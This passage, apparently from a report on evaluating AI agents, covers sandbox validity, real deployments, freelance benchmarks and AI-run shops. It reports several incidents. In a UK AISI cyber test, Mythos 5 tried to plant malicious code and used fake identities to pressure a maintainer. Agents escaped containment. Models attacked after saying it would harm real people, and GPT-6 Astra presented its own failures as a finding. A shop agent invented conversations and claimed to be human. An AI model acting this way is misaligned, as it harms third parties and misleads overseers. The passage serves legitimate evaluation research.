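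Measures like pass^k also assume that attempts are independent, meaning that what an agent does in one run doesn't affect the next. That assumption failed in a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026.

### When the sandbox isn't sealed

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on two simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge. The institute left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks.

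In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

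One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Their runs were therefore not independent, and a success in one could have depended on work from another.

The test also had a task validity flaw. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. A failure in such a run is poor evidence of limited skill. The faulty prompts may also have encouraged the attacks, but they can't fully explain them, because some agents attacked even with correct instructions.

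Internet access was open by design, so this wasn't an escape from the sandbox. Scientific American distinguishes it from other incidents in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment and Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected tests to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

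Accidental connections can be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of runs that contained the fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

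Evaluators therefore cannot rely only on their belief that a sandbox is sealed. UK AISI now requires a specific reason for granting internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

### Whether agents treat the sandbox as real

An agent can learn a lot about its surroundings without leaving the sandbox. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that a sandboxed agent had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of its research history. An agent that knows it is being tested may behave differently.

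Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in July, describing the real people it was targeting as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the institute's study of why this happened, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. They took a summary of the run from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue. A program simulated all the results, so nobody was at risk.

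The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the situation. After about four pieces of evidence, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 pieces of evidence. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

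When a taxonomy tests judgement by asking questions, the answers show whether a model can recognise a limit, but not whether it will respect that limit during a long task.

The replays are limited because the maintainer is now simulated, so a model that says so is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Claude models, but they think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. A low attack rate can therefore come from better conduct or from better detection of tests.

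A high attack rate is more informative. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent says its environment is simulated. That seems right, because Mythos 5 also said that real people were simulated.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the company called the behaviour severe. Anthropic had earlier replayed one of its own incidents with Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and found that both caused harm substantially less often than Mythos 5 and did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. The company was cautious about applying this result to the real world.

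It is less clear how much an agent's belief that its environment is fake affects scores for ordinary capabilities. An agent has little reason to search a calendar badly just because the calendar is fake. But it might take less care over a refund or a duplicate booking if it thinks the customer doesn't exist. An evaluator could test this by running the same tasks with more and less realistic sandbox contents, then comparing how often the agent checks its work and breaks rules.

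## Comparison with agents in real use

Agents in real use usually get much less freedom than agents in a sandbox. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 described a system in production or in a pilot. Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Gaia2, by comparison, allows 200 steps.

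The 68% figure comes from 60 answers, so its standard error is about six percentage points. The sample also wasn't random, because the researchers recruited largely through their own networks and events for people who build agents. They advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Why the runs are short

Ritchie and colleagues, who proposed the five-level hierarchy, take the ten-step figure as a sign of "genuine capability limitations". They are partly right. Reliability was the main problem in Pan and colleagues' study, and the teams said they limited steps partly because agents' plans were unpredictable.

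But a sensible limit also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An agent with an independent 1% chance of error at each step gets through ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time and a hundred steps 37% of the time. A team might accept a hundred steps from an agent that drafts bug reports for engineers, but fewer than ten from one that files insurance claims.

Some runs are probably short because the task takes few steps. Of the 20 teams, 16 gave their agent a fixed workflow, often adapted from an existing business process. One agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. A more capable model wouldn't need more steps for this task.

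Several teams also narrowed what their agents could do because of security and compliance requirements in older systems. In its labour market research, Anthropic lists legal constraints, software requirements and human checks among the reasons why use can lag behind capability. It gives the example of authorising drug refills, which a language model could speed up in theory but which the company hasn't seen Claude do.

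Cost is a weaker explanation, at least for these teams, who told Pan and colleagues that running a model costs very little compared with the experts it assists. If anything, cost is a reason for longer runs, since every stop takes up somebody's time.

### Longer runs in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has more recent data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It measures how long the agent works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users was doubling.

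Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It points out that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, and that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take people nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure isn't directly comparable with how long an agent runs. Most people also wouldn't leave an agent alone at a 50% success rate.

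Anthropic's internal data are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees may also have become better at giving instructions, and the company has a commercial interest in people using its agents more.

None of this shows whether the ten-step figure has changed, because Anthropic measured minutes in one product and Pan and colleagues counted steps in many. It does show that an agent's freedom depends on who is using it. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. They had apparently moved from checking every action in advance to stepping in when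 something went wrong. (People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.)

### Which sandbox difficulties occur at work

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. This suggests that AGIBenchmark's corrected dates and quantities are closer to everyday use than Gaia2's rescheduled calls, at least for coding.

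When Claude stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of the time), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Unlike an agent in Gaia2's ambiguity scenarios, it usually had to decide for itself whether a doubt was worth raising. These figures leave out the times Claude should have asked but didn't. A sandbox is better for measuring those because the evaluator knows where the ambiguity is.

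Speed seems to matter less in real use than in Gaia2, where an agent has 25 seconds of leeway. Among the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. Only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time, including two that build voice agents. GPT-5 scored zero on Gaia2's time scenarios, which would be a serious concern for the two voice-agent teams but would hardly matter to a team that processes requests overnight.

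Deployed agents also have their models replaced, which the tool experiments don't cover. Developers tune the instructions and the scaffold to one model's behavior, so a new model can break an agent even when its tools stay the same. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on work that clients had paid freelancers to do. Its 240 projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, are worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of human work and $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

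| | Best agent | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first row comes from United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*, which also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1% and GPT-5 at 1.7%. Those three agents' scores were one project apart, so their ranking was not meaningful. The November score, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a standard error of about three points. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, so most of the year's progress came with a single release.

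Some of the earlier rise came from better scaffolds. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center found this useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. This closely matches the sandbox results from AGIBenchmark, where agents usually submitted their work as finished without checking an unclear reply.

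Other failures have no obvious place in the sandbox taxonomies. One project required a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5 produced a convincing ring, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. A client would have rejected the result even though the agent had used its tools, followed the brief and stuck to the facts. In another project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed.

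Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of the first agents' failures involved poor-quality work and 35.7% involved incomplete deliverables, so poor quality was the more common problem even when agents failed almost everything. Anthropic's table lists only scores, so it doesn't show whether this was still true of the 141 projects that Fable 5.2 failed.

Sandboxes tend to leave out this kind of quality because it is hard to verify automatically. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an agent that opened the files and judged them as a client would. It set the judge's threshold so that earlier models got about the right score. Among newer models, the judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from the human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost correctly. Such a judge can therefore show which agents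 are better but may greatly overstate how many jobs they can do.

Human working time also does not always predict how difficult a task is for agents. METR's software tasks generally get harder for agents as they take people longer, but success on the index's freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly with human hours. A program can produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours, but it may fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

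Unlike a job, a freelance project used as a test is self-contained and has a clear brief, so it hardly measures whether an agent can clarify a vague request or handle a change.

### A shop with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while Andon Labs employees filled the fridge.

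Several of its failures also occur in simulation. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, much as GPT-4o mini charged too little in Vending-Bench. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. At the end of March, it invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and became suspicious when a real one corrected it. It then claimed to be a person in a blue blazer and sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. The simulated agent that reported its daily fee to the FBI had similarly built on a false belief until it called for outside help. But the office agent recovered within about a day, after deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered.

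Employees also talked the office agent into discounts and free goods. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, the agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then brought them back within days. The original Vending-Bench couldn't have revealed this behavior because its simulated customers never haggled; a formula calculated how much they bought at each price.

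Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop's weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared after the company switched to newer models and changed the scaffold. The new software always showed what each item had cost, and new instructions made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic considers these procedures among the most effective changes. That's plausible, but Anthropic made many changes at once, and employees were also getting tired of asking for deals.

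A second agent, appointed as chief executive, reduced discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. An evaluation that measured only discounts would have missed these other results and judged the agent a success.

Other problems came from situations nobody had planned for. The agents were willing to agree a price for onions months in advance, which a 1958 US law bans. The shopkeeper agent also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. A sandbox can test whether an agent obeys the rules in its instructions, but in these cases the agent needed to realise that an unstated rule might exist.

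Claude was generous in the office, but in the later simulation Opus 4.6 promised a refund and then kept the money. The models and instructions were different, so this doesn't prove that agents are kinder to real customers. But it would be risky to assume that an agent will have the same faults in a real shop as in a simulated one.

More recent AI-run businesses have had trouble too. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an AI manager in San Francisco that had forgotten the staff policy it wrote when it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days. The forgotten policy clearly points to a memory problem. The café's poor sales could have many causes, including some that a human manager couldn't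 overcome either.

Real profits can mislead in the same way as simulated ones. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports a test in which Andon Labs gave three frontier models five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent so little, although it sold nothing. The test was also very short for a new business to make a profit.

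### Do sandbox scores predict results at work?

A sandbox score has predictive validity if agents that score higher also do better in real use. To test this directly, evaluators can give several agents the same real work, record their errors, and correlate the errors with the agents' earlier scores on each capability. The sample should include agents with poor scores. If a company deploys only the highest scorers, their scores will be so similar that even a sandbox that predicts performance well may show little correlation.

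Pan and colleagues' interviews show why such data are hard to collect. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own, and some errors take a long time to discover. For example, a mistake by an agent that prepares insurance claims may go unnoticed until an insurer refuses to pay.

Anthropic's November table allows a rough comparison between benchmarks and the freelance projects.

| | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
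|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 (desktop tasks) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 17.9% |

The four models rank in the same order on AutomationBench as on the freelance projects, but this is weak evidence because there are only four models and the table includes several other benchmarks. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. Opus 5.5 scored two points below Fable 5.2 on OSWorld's desktop tasks but completed only about half as many freelance projects.

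High scores also don't guarantee acceptable work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI employees regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but on every task Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the top two models on Epoch's general capability index also fell short of its standard for employees.

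One result carried over into daily work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Recording how often employees correct those charts would give Epoch a small but direct check on whether the test result holds in practice.
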